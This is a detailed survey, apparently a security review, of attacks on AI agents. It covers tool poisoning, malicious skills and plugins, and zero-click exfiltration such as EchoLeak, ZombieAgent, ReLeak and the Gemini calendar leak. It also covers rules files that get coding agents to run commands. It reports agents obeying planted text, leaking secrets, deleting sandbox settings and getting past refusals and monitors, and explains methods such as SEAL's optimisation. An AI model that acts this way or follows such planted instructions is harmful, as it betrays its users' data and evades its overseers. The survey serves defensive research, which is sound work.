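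This is surprising, because models have a reliable way to tell who wrote what. The software separates messages with reserved markers that an outsider cannot produce, and it passes any typed imitation to the model as ordinary characters. A model would only need to look back to the last genuine marker, and Edelman and colleagues show that even a two-layer network could do so.

Their explanation is that training gives models little reason to learn this rule. In ordinary conversations, a model can also identify the speaker from the text's style or from anything that resembles a marker, and it will almost always be right. These shortcuts fail only when someone deliberately creates a mismatch. The team then trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist text that merely sounded like a user. It became very good at this but remained vulnerable to imitation markers in Qwen's own format. Training it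 against imitation markers didn't help it resist imitated style either.

That may be why models can become good at ignoring planted instructions and still accept forged records. If anything, fields should be harder to protect than messages, because an outsider can type the punctuation that separates JSON fields but not the reserved markers that separate messages. Only the backslash added by escaping shows that the punctuation he typed is not a real field boundary.

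### False values in the right place

Even a model that reads every delimiter correctly could act on false data if an attacker puts a false value in a field he is allowed to fill. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) call this value substitution in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. In one of their examples, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text. The agent finds the package's name in a forum post, whose writer could have named a different package. Checking that the field contains a package name would not detect the substitution, because the false value is also a package name.

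Choi and colleagues would not count this as agent data injection, because the model correctly reads the name as part of a stranger's post. They exclude CVs that list invented experience in hidden text for the same reason, though other researchers have studied such CVs as a way to mislead automated hiring.

Seip and colleagues also define trusted data more strictly. Their system treats content as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to change. Even the time of a post is untrusted, because its author chose when to post. Choi and colleagues trust an email's sender field, which would probably fail this rule because whoever sends the email determines what appears there.

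## How can the tools themselves mislead an agent?

In the attacks described so far, legitimate tools returned text written by an outsider. An attacker can also supply the tool itself. Its description enters the agent's context as soon as the agent's application connects to the MCP server, and the model reads it at every step, even if it never uses the tool. The user often doesn't see this description.

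The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 and named it tool poisoning. It takes four forms, and a careful user can catch only some of them:

| Form | Where the attacker's text is | Could a user find it by reading the description before approving the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | In the tool's description | Yes, if the application shows the full text |
| Changed tool | In a description the operator alters after approval | No |
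| Interfering tool | In one tool's description, but about another tool | Yes, if the application shows the full text |
| Text in results | In what the tool returns | No |

### A calculator that reads private keys

In the first experiment in *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs wrote a tool that adds two numbers and accepts a free-text note. The tool's description contained instructions to read two files on the user's machine and copy them into the note. One was Cursor's MCP settings file, which often holds passwords for other services, and the other was a private key for logging in to other computers. The model was also supposed to talk about the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files.

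When a user asked Cursor for a sum, the agent read both files and sent them to the malicious server in the tool call. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified version, and even the expanded view hid the key.

Models have good reason to take tool descriptions seriously. An honest description may tell the model to look up a customer's number before opening the customer's record, and an agent that ignored such advice would use its tools badly. The malicious text imitated this advice by presenting the two files as necessary for the tool to work.

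A user who reads every description is still exposed, because the operator can send a different one later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. It recommends that applications store a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each description and check the description against it before using the tool.

In the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another adding tool. The adding tool's description gave a made-up technical reason for sending all emails to one address. Cursor sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool, so its log can show only calls to the trusted email tool, with the attacker's address among the arguments.

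Willison describes agents as extremely vulnerable to "confused deputy" attacks, in which an outsider gets a program to use its legitimate access on the outsider's behalf. The email tool did what the agent requested, and the agent had the user's permission to send email.

Attacks through text in tool results overlap with those using planted tickets and error reports, because a legitimate tool can return text written by a stranger. Pluto Security found an example in the official MCP connector of Apify, a service that collects data from web pages. Text on a collected page could trigger a second, unrequested Apify action under the user's account. A malicious tool operator has more freedom than someone who writes a web page, since the operator could return harmless results during testing and change them later.

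Invariant Labs, which sold security products for agents, ran its demonstrations on a single product and reported no success rate. The demonstrations show that a tool can mislead an agent this way, but not how reliably it can do so during a long task.

### Poisoning that waits for a condition

The calculator's harmful behavior appeared on first use, so a cautious tester might have caught it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, studied tools that stay inactive until a certain condition arises. They disguised a malicious tool as a translation utility, and its description recommended using it whenever retrieved text contained a particular kind of corruption. The attacker then plants a corrupted string where the agent is likely to read it.

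The simple version of this attack works less often as the task goes on. In a 20-step task, the researchers put the string into a single tool result, testing each position from the second step to the last 20 times. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, ignored the tool almost from the start. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes called it in the early steps but hardly ever later. This is a problem for an attacker who can't predict when the agent will come across the string.

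Zhou and colleagues call an attack ε-persistent if the agent calls the malicious tool with probability at least ε at every step where the condition holds. The score is therefore the lowest probability across those steps, and it was close to 0 for the simple attack. The researchers suspected that the model stopped mentioning the corrupted text in its reasoning once the context had grown long. To test this, they inserted "Given the corrupted text" at the start of the reasoning, and the small Qwen model's score rose to about 0.9.

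An attacker normally can't write in a model's reasoning, so SEAL searches for a string z that makes the model produce such a phrase by itself. It tries to minimise

L(z) = L_elicit(z) + λ L_ppl(z)

L_elicit is small when the model is likely to begin its reasoning with the chosen phrase. L_ppl is small when the string resembles plausible text, which helps it get past gibberish filters. λ sets the balance between the two. The program replaces the string's tokens one by one and keeps the changes that help. It repeats this for many simulated tasks and steps, then merges the results into one string that works across them.

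In a second version, the tool is presented as a way to resolve conflicting information, and its description contains the optimised text. This version needs no planted string and takes effect when other tools return contradictory results.

The attacker can do all this in advance on an open model. He has to know the general kind of task and the tools involved, but not the user's request or which model the agent runs on. Zhou and colleagues tested seven scenarios, including Wikipedia research, film recommendations and Google Maps. They counted how often the agent called the malicious tool at the step where the condition arose. Pooled over the scenarios, with 52 runs behind each figure, the rates were:

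| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tool poisoning | 7.7% | 73.1% |
| SEAL with a planted string | 75.0% | 90.4% |
| SEAL triggered by a contradiction | 78.8% | 76.9% |

SEAL made a large difference on Qwen, but simple poisoning worked most of the time on Llama, and both are small models from 2024. The strings also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though the contradiction version transferred less well to other models. Calling the tool counted as success, so the rates don't measure how much harm would follow.

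The results against defences are probably more worrying. The researchers had GPT-4o inspect tool descriptions before the agent could use them. It caught all five older kinds of injection and raised no false alarms, but it missed every SEAL description. An honest repair tool's description might well recommend it for corrupted text too, so a better checker may also struggle to tell them apart. The researchers also had GPT-5 read the agent's reasoning and block suspicious changes of tool. It missed at least two thirds of the successful planted-string attacks in every scenario, and blocked half of the honest runs in one scenario.

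### Skills and plugins

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A plugin packages skills with other add-ons, such as MCP server settings. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published a common plugin format in August 2026.

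An attacker who writes a skill can put instructions directly in it, because the agent is supposed to follow the skill. This also makes skills harder to supervise than MCP tools. According to Noma Security, as reported in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, a company can log an MCP tool's inputs and outputs, but a skill's effect depends on the conversation, so nobody can list in advance what it will make the agent do.

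Tools can also act with little consent from the user. Red Hat (2026) notes that components of Claude Code plugins run without a sandbox and with all of the user's permissions. A skill can start a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server, though the user agreed only to the installation. Settings files in a code repository can take effect with even less consent, when a developer merely opens a folder.

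According to Vaughan, Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded 95.5% to 96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code. In a different test reported in Vaughan's *ClawSentry* (2026), injections that fit the skill's context succeeded about 40% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.5 and no added protection. The tests used different skills, so the gap between 40% and 96% is weak evidence of which agent is safer. Vaughan considers obvious injections solved for the leading models and contextual ones unsolved.

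Confirmed malicious skills seem to be rare. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16%, with one attacker responsible for more than half of them. It also cites a study by the security firm Snyk that found a critical issue in 13.4% of skills, but that category includes exposed passwords and other mistakes by honest authors.

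A few malicious skills can reach many people. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers copying existing skills and later adding code that steals passwords, which is a rug pull. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although a download count can include repeated and automated downloads.

### What OX Security flagged

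The security company OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm, from PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python code, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports how often the components that OX flagged as suspicious relied on instructions to the agent, and how often on code that runs when someone installs or loads the component:

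| Among flagged components | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | Code that runs at installation or loading |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 22% | 16% |
| Agent skills | 26% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the flagged items, not of all 542,207 components. Of the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained planted instructions and at least 62% showed neither pattern, so OX must have flagged the latter for other reasons. Among flagged skills, 44% contained instructions to send data out.

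Traditional tools for checking packages look closely at installation code, because criminals have often hidden malware there. That check would have found nothing in any of the flagged skills, which matters to anyone choosing a scanner.

OX also found that 82% of the malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version it saw. Rug pulls may therefore be less common than servers that are malicious from the start, and comparing versions would not have exposed most of the malicious servers. Inspecting the code is often impossible too, since 67% ran on the publisher's own machines.

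Marketplaces that list these servers do little checking. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 public MCP servers. According to OX, nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. OX sells products for securing software supply chains, so it benefits if companies decide they need their own checks.

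### A pinned plugin that the agent didn't check

Marketplaces can guard against rug pulls by pinning a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one exact snapshot of its files in git, the system developers use to track changes. Someone reviews that snapshot once, and every agent should install the same files from then on.

In September 2026 the security company AIR published a way around this in *Plugin4Shell*. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Git lets a developer give a branch, or parallel version of the code, a name that looks exactly like a hash (Constantin, 2026). If the owner of a plugin's repository does this and makes the branch the default, git uses the branch instead of the snapshot. The agent then installs the attacker's code and reports a normal pinned installation.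 Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw involving a different branch name.

The swap happens in the ordinary code that installs plugins, so an agent whose language model resisted every planted instruction would be just as exposed. A text editor that installs extensions could have the same bug. Constantin says the fix is one line of code that compares the installed snapshot with the pin and stops if they differ.

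The agent makes the bug more serious because its plugins inherit the employee's access to files, passwords and company systems. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves the pin to a newer snapshot, the swapped code can therefore automatically reach people who installed the plugin long ago.

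The attacker first has to control the plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and waiting or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR argues that both are realistic. It had previously spread its own skill to more than 26,000 agents, and it reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills that reached 134,000 agents.

The main version of the flaw also depends on where the plugin is stored, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, while Bitbucket and privately run git servers allow them. The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline seem to be the users of the four products, but only those with a plugin in a susceptible repository could have received swapped code. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says that companies using them were not affected.

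AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June. Updates to Claude Code (version 2.1.179) and Codex (version 0.146.0) have since removed it. Google will not fix it in Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had no fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited its rule on branch names, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins stored outside GitHub.

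Similar bugs turn up in how agents connect to MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes one in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that could let a malicious server run code on a developer's Windows machine during login. The company behind OpenCode told Pillar Security, which found the flaw, that malicious servers were outside its threat model. The company fixed the flaw in September without publishing a warning, so ordinary vulnerability scanners would not prompt users to update.

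Even a correctly checked pin may cover only part of what runs, because a server usually relies on dozens of packages by other authors. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026), the security company Corelight found that one MCP server, pinned to a single release, ran with 15 different sets of packages over five weeks because its launcher fetched current versions of those packages whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

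Corelight then froze five servers and all the packages they depend on. Nothing changed over two weeks and 457 starts. But one server had 40 packages older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those were important for security. A frozen server still needs regular review and updates, or it will keep running code with known flaws.

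## How does private data leave through ordinary tool calls?

Planted tickets, forged fields and poisoned tools all get an attacker's text into the agent's context. The agent works inside the victim's accounts, and an outsider usually can't see its answers. To steal data, the attacker therefore also has to make the agent, or a program that handles its output, send the data somewhere the attacker can read it. Security researchers call this exfiltration.

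Data leaves most simply when the attacker runs the tool, as with Invariant Labs' calculator, where the tool call itself delivered the private key. Most attackers don't control any of the agent's tools and must use the ones the user has already connected. Opening a web page, showing an image, saving a document and creating a calendar entry can all carry data out. Removing these abilities would make an agent safer but much less useful.

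### An image that doesn't exist

In SalesBleed, the agent put stolen values into an image's address, and the browser leaked them just by looking up the domain name. More often, the browser leaks the data by requesting the image from the attacker's server, which normally logs every requested address. The attacker then reads the stolen values in the log.

A clear example is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security found in January 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office applications and can search an employee's mail and files. The attacker only had to send an email. Kundu notes in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that the message contained no phishing link or malware. The attack is called zero-click because the victim does nothing beyond using Copilot as usual.

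*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past each of several Microsoft defences. A classifier that looks for planted instructions failed to recognise the email as an attack. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a form of Markdown that puts the address separately from the link text.

The last defence was a content security policy, a web page's list of the sites from which the browser may load content. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

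Microsoft took nearly five months to fix the flaw. According to Kundu, it first tried and failed to block the attack's pathways in each affected application, then delayed a patch it had ready in April because its engineers found more flaws in May. Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company.

Images are still a common way for private data to leave. In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, PromptArmor cites its own earlier findings of this kind in five other products, including Codex, the email program Superhuman and Hugging Face's chat service.

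### Spelling out a key

ChatGPT can open web pages itself, so an attacker doesn't need the user's browser to load anything. In early attacks, the attacker planted text containing an address and an instruction for ChatGPT to add the stolen data to it. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open an address only if it was exactly as ChatGPT had received it.

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes a way around this ban. In its main attack, a user has connected ChatGPT to Gmail and asks it to do something with the mailbox. ChatGPT reads an email from the attacker, which contains a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. Following the email's instructions, ChatGPT finds a secret, converts it to lower case and opens the addresses in the order that spells it out. The ban doesn't stop this because ChatGPT never alters an address.

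OpenAI's servers make these requests, so the traffic never crosses the victim's network, where a company's firewall could detect it. Radware also tried a version that used images in the user's browser, but found it less reliable and easier to block.

If the email lists M addresses, each visit to one of them leaks at most log₂ M bits. With one address for each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, that is about 5.2 bits per visit, so leaking a 20-character key takes 20 visits and conveys about 103 bits.

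Requests can reach the server in the wrong order, so Radware gave every position in the text its own set of addresses. A block of b characters needs 26 × b addresses for letters and 10 × b for digits, a total of 720 for the 20-character key. The extra addresses only record each character's position, so they don't make the leak any faster.

The conversion to lower case also makes the key harder for the attacker to recover. Many keys mix capital and small letters, and a random 20-character key of that sort contains about 17 letters. The attacker would have to try around 130,000 combinations of upper and lower case, or supply another 26 addresses for each position to distinguish capitals.

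At one character per visit, a 2,000-character email would take 2,000 visits, so this is a poor way to steal documents. It works well for short data such as passwords, names and login codes. A six-digit code takes only six visits. A shorter list of addresses wouldn't prevent the leak. With two addresses, each visit leaks one bit and the key takes 104 visits. Even with a single address, the attacker can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question from whether the agent opens it.

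Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and three days later sent an improved attack that it said worked every time, though it doesn't say how many times it tried. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT no longer opens links from emails unless the links appear in a well-known public index.

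This looks like a better rule than the old one, because hundreds of made-up addresses would not normally be in any index. But if the index accepts any page that a search engine has found, an attacker could publish 36 ordinary pages and wait for the index to list them. The rule also concerns links from emails, but Radware points out that planted instructions can also arrive in documents, tickets or code repositories. ZombieAgent also used ChatGPT's memory to keep the leak going in later conversations.

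### Microsoft's servers as go-betweens

The Teams service in EchoLeak was an early example of a wider problem. Large software companies run many services that fetch web addresses for tasks such as showing a preview or checking a file. If an agent can get one of these services to fetch an address containing private data, the request comes from a trusted company's servers, and most rules about what the user's browser may load don't apply.

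In June 2026 the security company Varonis showed how an attacker could steal data from Microsoft's Copilot through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the attack. When the victim clicked a link, Copilot searched the victim's data and gave an answer containing an image address at Bing. That address contained a second address, on the attacker's server, which included the stolen value. The browser sent a request to Bing, which then sent one to the attacker's server. The Next Web notes that the browser's policy did not apply to the second request. The most urgent targets were one-time login codes and password-reset links, which are often still valid a few minutes after they arrive.

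Aim Security's researchers joined Cato Networks, which bought the company in September 2025. On 3 December, the team's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new zero-click ways to get data out of Copilot. Each starts with an email that the employee never has to open. Copilot retrieves the email while handling an ordinary request and can then read whatever the employee is allowed to read.

Microsoft's protection against planted instructions failed again. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot refused when the email gave it a direct order but complied when the same order looked like a routine business requirement for finishing the user's task. The researchers found this wording partly by directing AI agents to write test prompts, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Письмо даже не нужно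 открывать*.

The three routes differ in how the data gets from Copilot to the attacker:

| Route | Where Copilot puts the data | What sends it outside | Microsoft's fix (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | In the address of an image in its answer | Bing | 15 November |
| Document | In a web address inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that it creates | A background service that processes files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage | 11 November |
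| Code | In a Python program that it runs in a sandbox | The program itself | 17 September |

The image route uses almost the same channel as SearchLeak but doesn't require a click. TechRadar names Teams as the intermediary, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* and Antipov name Bing. Whatever Microsoft did about SearchLeak in the summer, Bing would apparently still pass data to an outside server when Copilot's answer contained the right kind of address.

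The document route is probably the hardest to notice. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A monitor that watches the agent only while it works would record it creating a document, which is an ordinary use of Copilot. The request to the attacker's server comes later, from a different Microsoft service.

The code route contradicts Microsoft's documentation, which says that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. TechRadar explains that the sandbox had settings that directed programs' traffic through an intermediary. Cato instructed Copilot to delete those settings, and the program then connected directly to the internet. Code that an attacker has shaped doesn't have to follow such settings. The block would have held if Microsoft had enforced it outside the sandbox, where the program couldn't change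 it.

Cato, which sells security for AI systems, knew of no affected customers. It reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the fixes took between a few weeks and three and a half months. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team did not demonstrate all three routes running together. Customers can also use the code interpreter in agents they build with Microsoft's tools, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that the flaw affects those agents.

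### Calendars, tickets and comments

All these methods send the data to a server the attacker controls, so a company could in principle stop them by blocking every request to an unknown address. Blocking would not stop an agent from writing the data into a record the attacker can already read.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo demonstrated this kind of leak with Google Calendar and Gemini, Google's assistant. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions took effect when the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about the schedule, such as whether a certain day was free, and Gemini read that day's entries, including the invitation. Following the instructions, Gemini summarised the victim's private meetings, created a new calendar event with the summary in the description, and gave the victim a harmless answer.

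Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event Gemini created. No data went to an outside website, and creating events is a normal Gemini function. Google has fixed the problem.

Writing to a shared record can also leak much more data at once than visiting a list of fixed addresses. Gemini could put a whole day's meetings into a single calendar event description, while ZombieAgent needed a separate visit for every character. However, the attacker needs shared access to the record, which a company can remove by changing its permissions.

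The staged attacks on Supabase and Atlassian tickets leaked data in the same way, through the ticket itself, which a customer has to be able to read to get an answer. Agents that work on public code projects can leak data similarly through GitHub comments, which anyone can read.

To prevent leaks, a tool that writes a record would need to check who can read the record, where the text came from, and who was allowed to see it there. A support agent's reply to a customer can include data from that customer's own account, but including data from someone else's would be a leak. Ordinary ticket and calendar software stores permissions for each record, but nothing enforces them inside the agent's context.

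### Web search was off

In August 2026 PromptArmor, which sells risk assessments of AI products, published an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's agent for its work-tracking program Jira and its document system Confluence. In the demonstration, a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Following hidden instructions in the guide, Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's website, and opens the address without asking for approval.

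OpenAI had already blocked this basic method in ChatGPT by the time of ZombieAgent. PromptArmor found that Rovo's tool for opening web pages had no protection against addresses the agent had constructed itself. The attack can enter through an uploaded file, but the company says support tickets or data from connected services would also work.

The attack still worked after PromptArmor turned off web search for the whole organisation in the administrator settings. This stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it with the tool for opening search results, which can open any address. An administrator could reasonably have believed that Rovo could no longer connect to the outside. A user who reopened the conversation later would see the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the request.

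Rovo also displays images from its own answers, so data could still leave through this older route even if the page-opening tool were blocked. PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number but sent nothing further for more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

### Why the fixes keep missing something

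Varonis and the researchers now at Cato have between them published five sets of attacks on Microsoft's Copilot products in 18 months. The first was EchoLeak and the last was ReLeak. Varonis published *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) and then SearchLeak in the first half of 2026, and CoSnitch in August. Microsoft patched these flaws, and the researchers found others.

Each fix works as intended but blocks only one way of sending data out, so the attacker uses another. A content security policy restricts the browser, so the attacker uses Bing. The ban on changing addresses restricts how ChatGPT builds a request, so the attacker supplies complete addresses. Switching off web search in Rovo removes a search tool but leaves a browsing tool.

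Vendors try to block planted instructions, which would stop data from leaving by any route, but in these cases the attackers got through anyway. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that in CoSnitch, Copilot gave a reason for refusing each request, and the researchers learned from those reasons how its safeguards worked. In Reprompt, the later commands came from the attacker's server after the victim clicked a link, so someone who examined the first prompt could not tell what data the attacker was after.

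A company that wants to control the exits therefore needs a complete list of them, which would have to cover at least the following:

| What to list | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|
| Every tool that can contact an outside address | A setting can disable one tool and leave a related one working |
| Every program that displays the agent's output | Browsers and chat applications load images and link previews without asking |
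| Every service that later processes what the agent saves | It acts after the conversation ends and appears in different logs |
| Any place where the agent can run code | Code can ignore settings that ordinary programs respect, and a name lookup alone can carry data |
| Every record the agent can write, with everyone who can read it | The data never leaves approved systems |
| The agent's choices among approved addresses | Each address is harmless by itself |

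Few customers could draw up this list for a product like Copilot, because they can't see which of Microsoft's services fetch addresses in the background. Even Microsoft seems not to have had a full list. The list also grows with the product. Cato's researchers complain of "too little progress" since EchoLeak, which is a little harsh because two of their three routes depended on documents and code that Copilot makes or runs for the user. But those routes also support their point that every new ability may give data a new way out.

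Closing exits is still worthwhile. An attacker who has to extract an email character by character, instead of putting it all into one web address, needs many more requests, and a monitor can catch a long run of odd requests to one website. For the last row of the table, the practical aim is to make the leak slow and easy to notice, because an agent that can choose between two addresses can always pass on one bit.

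Private data can also leak without an attacker. In the 2026 PixelLeak case, coding agents published more than 13,000 private screenshots. A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing, because there were none. A check on what the agents could publish and who could see it might have caught both this leak and the calendar attack.

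## How does a repository file come to run code on a developer's machine?

An attacker who can get a coding agent to run one command can use that command to send out the developer's files, without needing image addresses or shared calendars. In Tenet's agentjacking attack, the command arrived in a fake error report. It can also arrive in a repository, the folder of files that makes up a software project. Developers copy, or clone, repositories from sites such as GitHub to try out a project or work on it.

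An attacker has several ways to get a file into a repository that other people will clone. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions malicious projects that look popular because of fake stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and trusted projects that attackers poison by taking over a maintainer's account. An attacker can also propose a useful-looking change and hope the maintainers accept it.

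The attacker's file can then lead to a running command in four ways, which differ in which program runs the command and how much the model has to get wrong:

| Route | What the attacker plants | What runs the command | Does the attack have to mislead the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed text | Instructions in a rules file, README or comment | The agent, through a tool call | Yes, into running a command |
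| Edited settings | Instructions to change a settings file | The code editor, when it reads the new settings | Yes, but only into editing a file |
| Project settings | A settings file | The agent's own program, when the developer opens the project | No |
| Setup | Ordinary-looking setup steps that fetch a command from elsewhere | A setup script that the agent starts | Only into following the project's setup notes |

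### Text that the agent obeys

Many projects contain a rules file, which gives coding agents guidance on things like naming and code style. The agent loads it before starting work and is supposed to follow it. Developers also download rules files written by other people, and one popular collection has more than 33,000 stars. An attacker can add a command to such a file. When a developer later asks for something ordinary, such as tidying up the code, the agent treats the command as part of the task and runs it.

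Attackers can use other files too. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) reports that agents treat a README, the file that explains a project and how to install it, as authoritative documentation and follow its links to further pages. In the code editor Windsurf, an attacker could put malicious instructions in a file's name, according to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

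*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, reports the first large test of this kind of attack. The researchers took 314 harmful tasks from a public collection that companies use to test their security software. The tasks covered 70 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The researchers removed openly hostile words such as "steal", hid each task in a rules file, and asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does). They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot on small public projects, with both editors set to run commands without asking for approval.

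The widely quoted 84% success rate is the highest result from five projects, all tested with Cursor choosing the model. The lowest was 66.9%. On one of these projects, the team also compared editors and models. Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4 ran the attacker's commands in 69.1% of tests, Copilot with the same model in 52.2%, and Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.1%. The editor evidently made a difference, even with the same model.

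A program counted an attack as successful if the commands the agent ran were a fairly loose match for the expected ones. The researchers checked 339 results by hand and reached the same verdict 99.1% of the time. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole harmful action, so a stricter count would lower the highest success rate to roughly 75%.

Most of the planted texts described a task and left the agent to work out the commands. When one text asked for Amazon cloud passwords, Cursor searched the entire disk, narrowed the search to the users' home folders, and then listed the contents of the folder where such passwords are usually kept. A fixed script would have needed that location in advance.

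In a smaller test with 20 tasks, between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded whether the developer mentioned the rules file or asked for something unrelated to refactoring. The wording of the planted text had a much larger effect than the developer's request. The attack worked 17 times when a heading made the task compulsory, even with no further excuse, but never when the text gave only the excuse that the task was for debugging.

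### What later tests found

All of this dates from 2025, and the attacks used plain wording on models that their makers have since replaced. The later tests differ too much in design to show a trend, but coding agents still ran attackers' code in many of them.

Zhu and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.4 in 1,920 runs, using 20 real projects and letting the agent act without approval. They planted code that would send out a secret, either in a test file or in a file that controls installation. The agent didn't have to obey any text in these tests, because running the file was enough. The results depended heavily on what the user had asked for:

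| The user's request | Share of runs in which the secret left |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

An agent that fixes a bug may never run the poisoned file, which explains part of the difference. But agents also seem to treat the same kind of code differently depending on their task. In two runs on the same project, the agent asked to install it noticed a suspicious command in the installation file and warned the user. The agent asked to run the tests read a poisoned test file and kept running it while trying to get the tests to pass.

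The researchers then added written security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent warned users more often but did not reliably stop the attacks, often because it warned them only after the code had run. The pattern across tasks also held for Codex with GPT-5.5, for OpenCode, and for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, although Claude Code was the most resistant.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reported lower rates for ordinary planted instructions, though it tested only 30 such cases. They succeeded in seven (23.3%) on Codex with GPT-5.4 and five (16.7%) on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. When the planted text was already in the files that the agent loads as its own instructions and memory, the rates rose to 65% on Codex and 21.7% on Claude Code. This supports the idea that planted instructions work better in rules files than in ordinary documents. All these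 rates probably overstate how often an arbitrary attack would succeed, because the pipeline kept only attacks that had already worked on another agent.

Real attackers may also be less skilled than researchers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) replayed planted instructions found on GitHub, and the instructions failed against four of five current models.

### Settings that the agent edits

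A developer can require approval for every command. In August 2025 Aim Labs, the research team that had found EchoLeak, published a flaw in Cursor that bypassed this approval because the agent only had to edit a file. Aim Labs called the flaw CurXecute, and it is listed as CVE-2025-54135 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Cursor keeps its list of MCP servers in a settings file, and each entry contains the command that starts the server. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes the attack in these steps:

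1. A developer connects Cursor to Slack through an MCP server.
2. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, with text that encourages the agent to improve the settings file by adding an entry.
3. Cursor fetches the message, and the agent suggests the edit.
4. Cursor saves the suggested edit to disk before the developer has accepted or rejected it.
5. Cursor sees a new server in the list and immediately runs its command.

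The developer could reject the suggestion, but the command had already run. The planted text came from Slack in this demonstration, but Abu says it could come from any outside content the agent reads through an MCP server. A README or a comment in a cloned project should work just as well.

The official record describes a slightly different weakness. According to GCVE (2025), Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing hidden settings file but not before creating a new one, so the attack worked in projects that did not have the file yet. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes the flaw as exploitable if "chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". This is accurate, but an agent that reads Slack messages or strangers' code will eventually encounter injected instructions.

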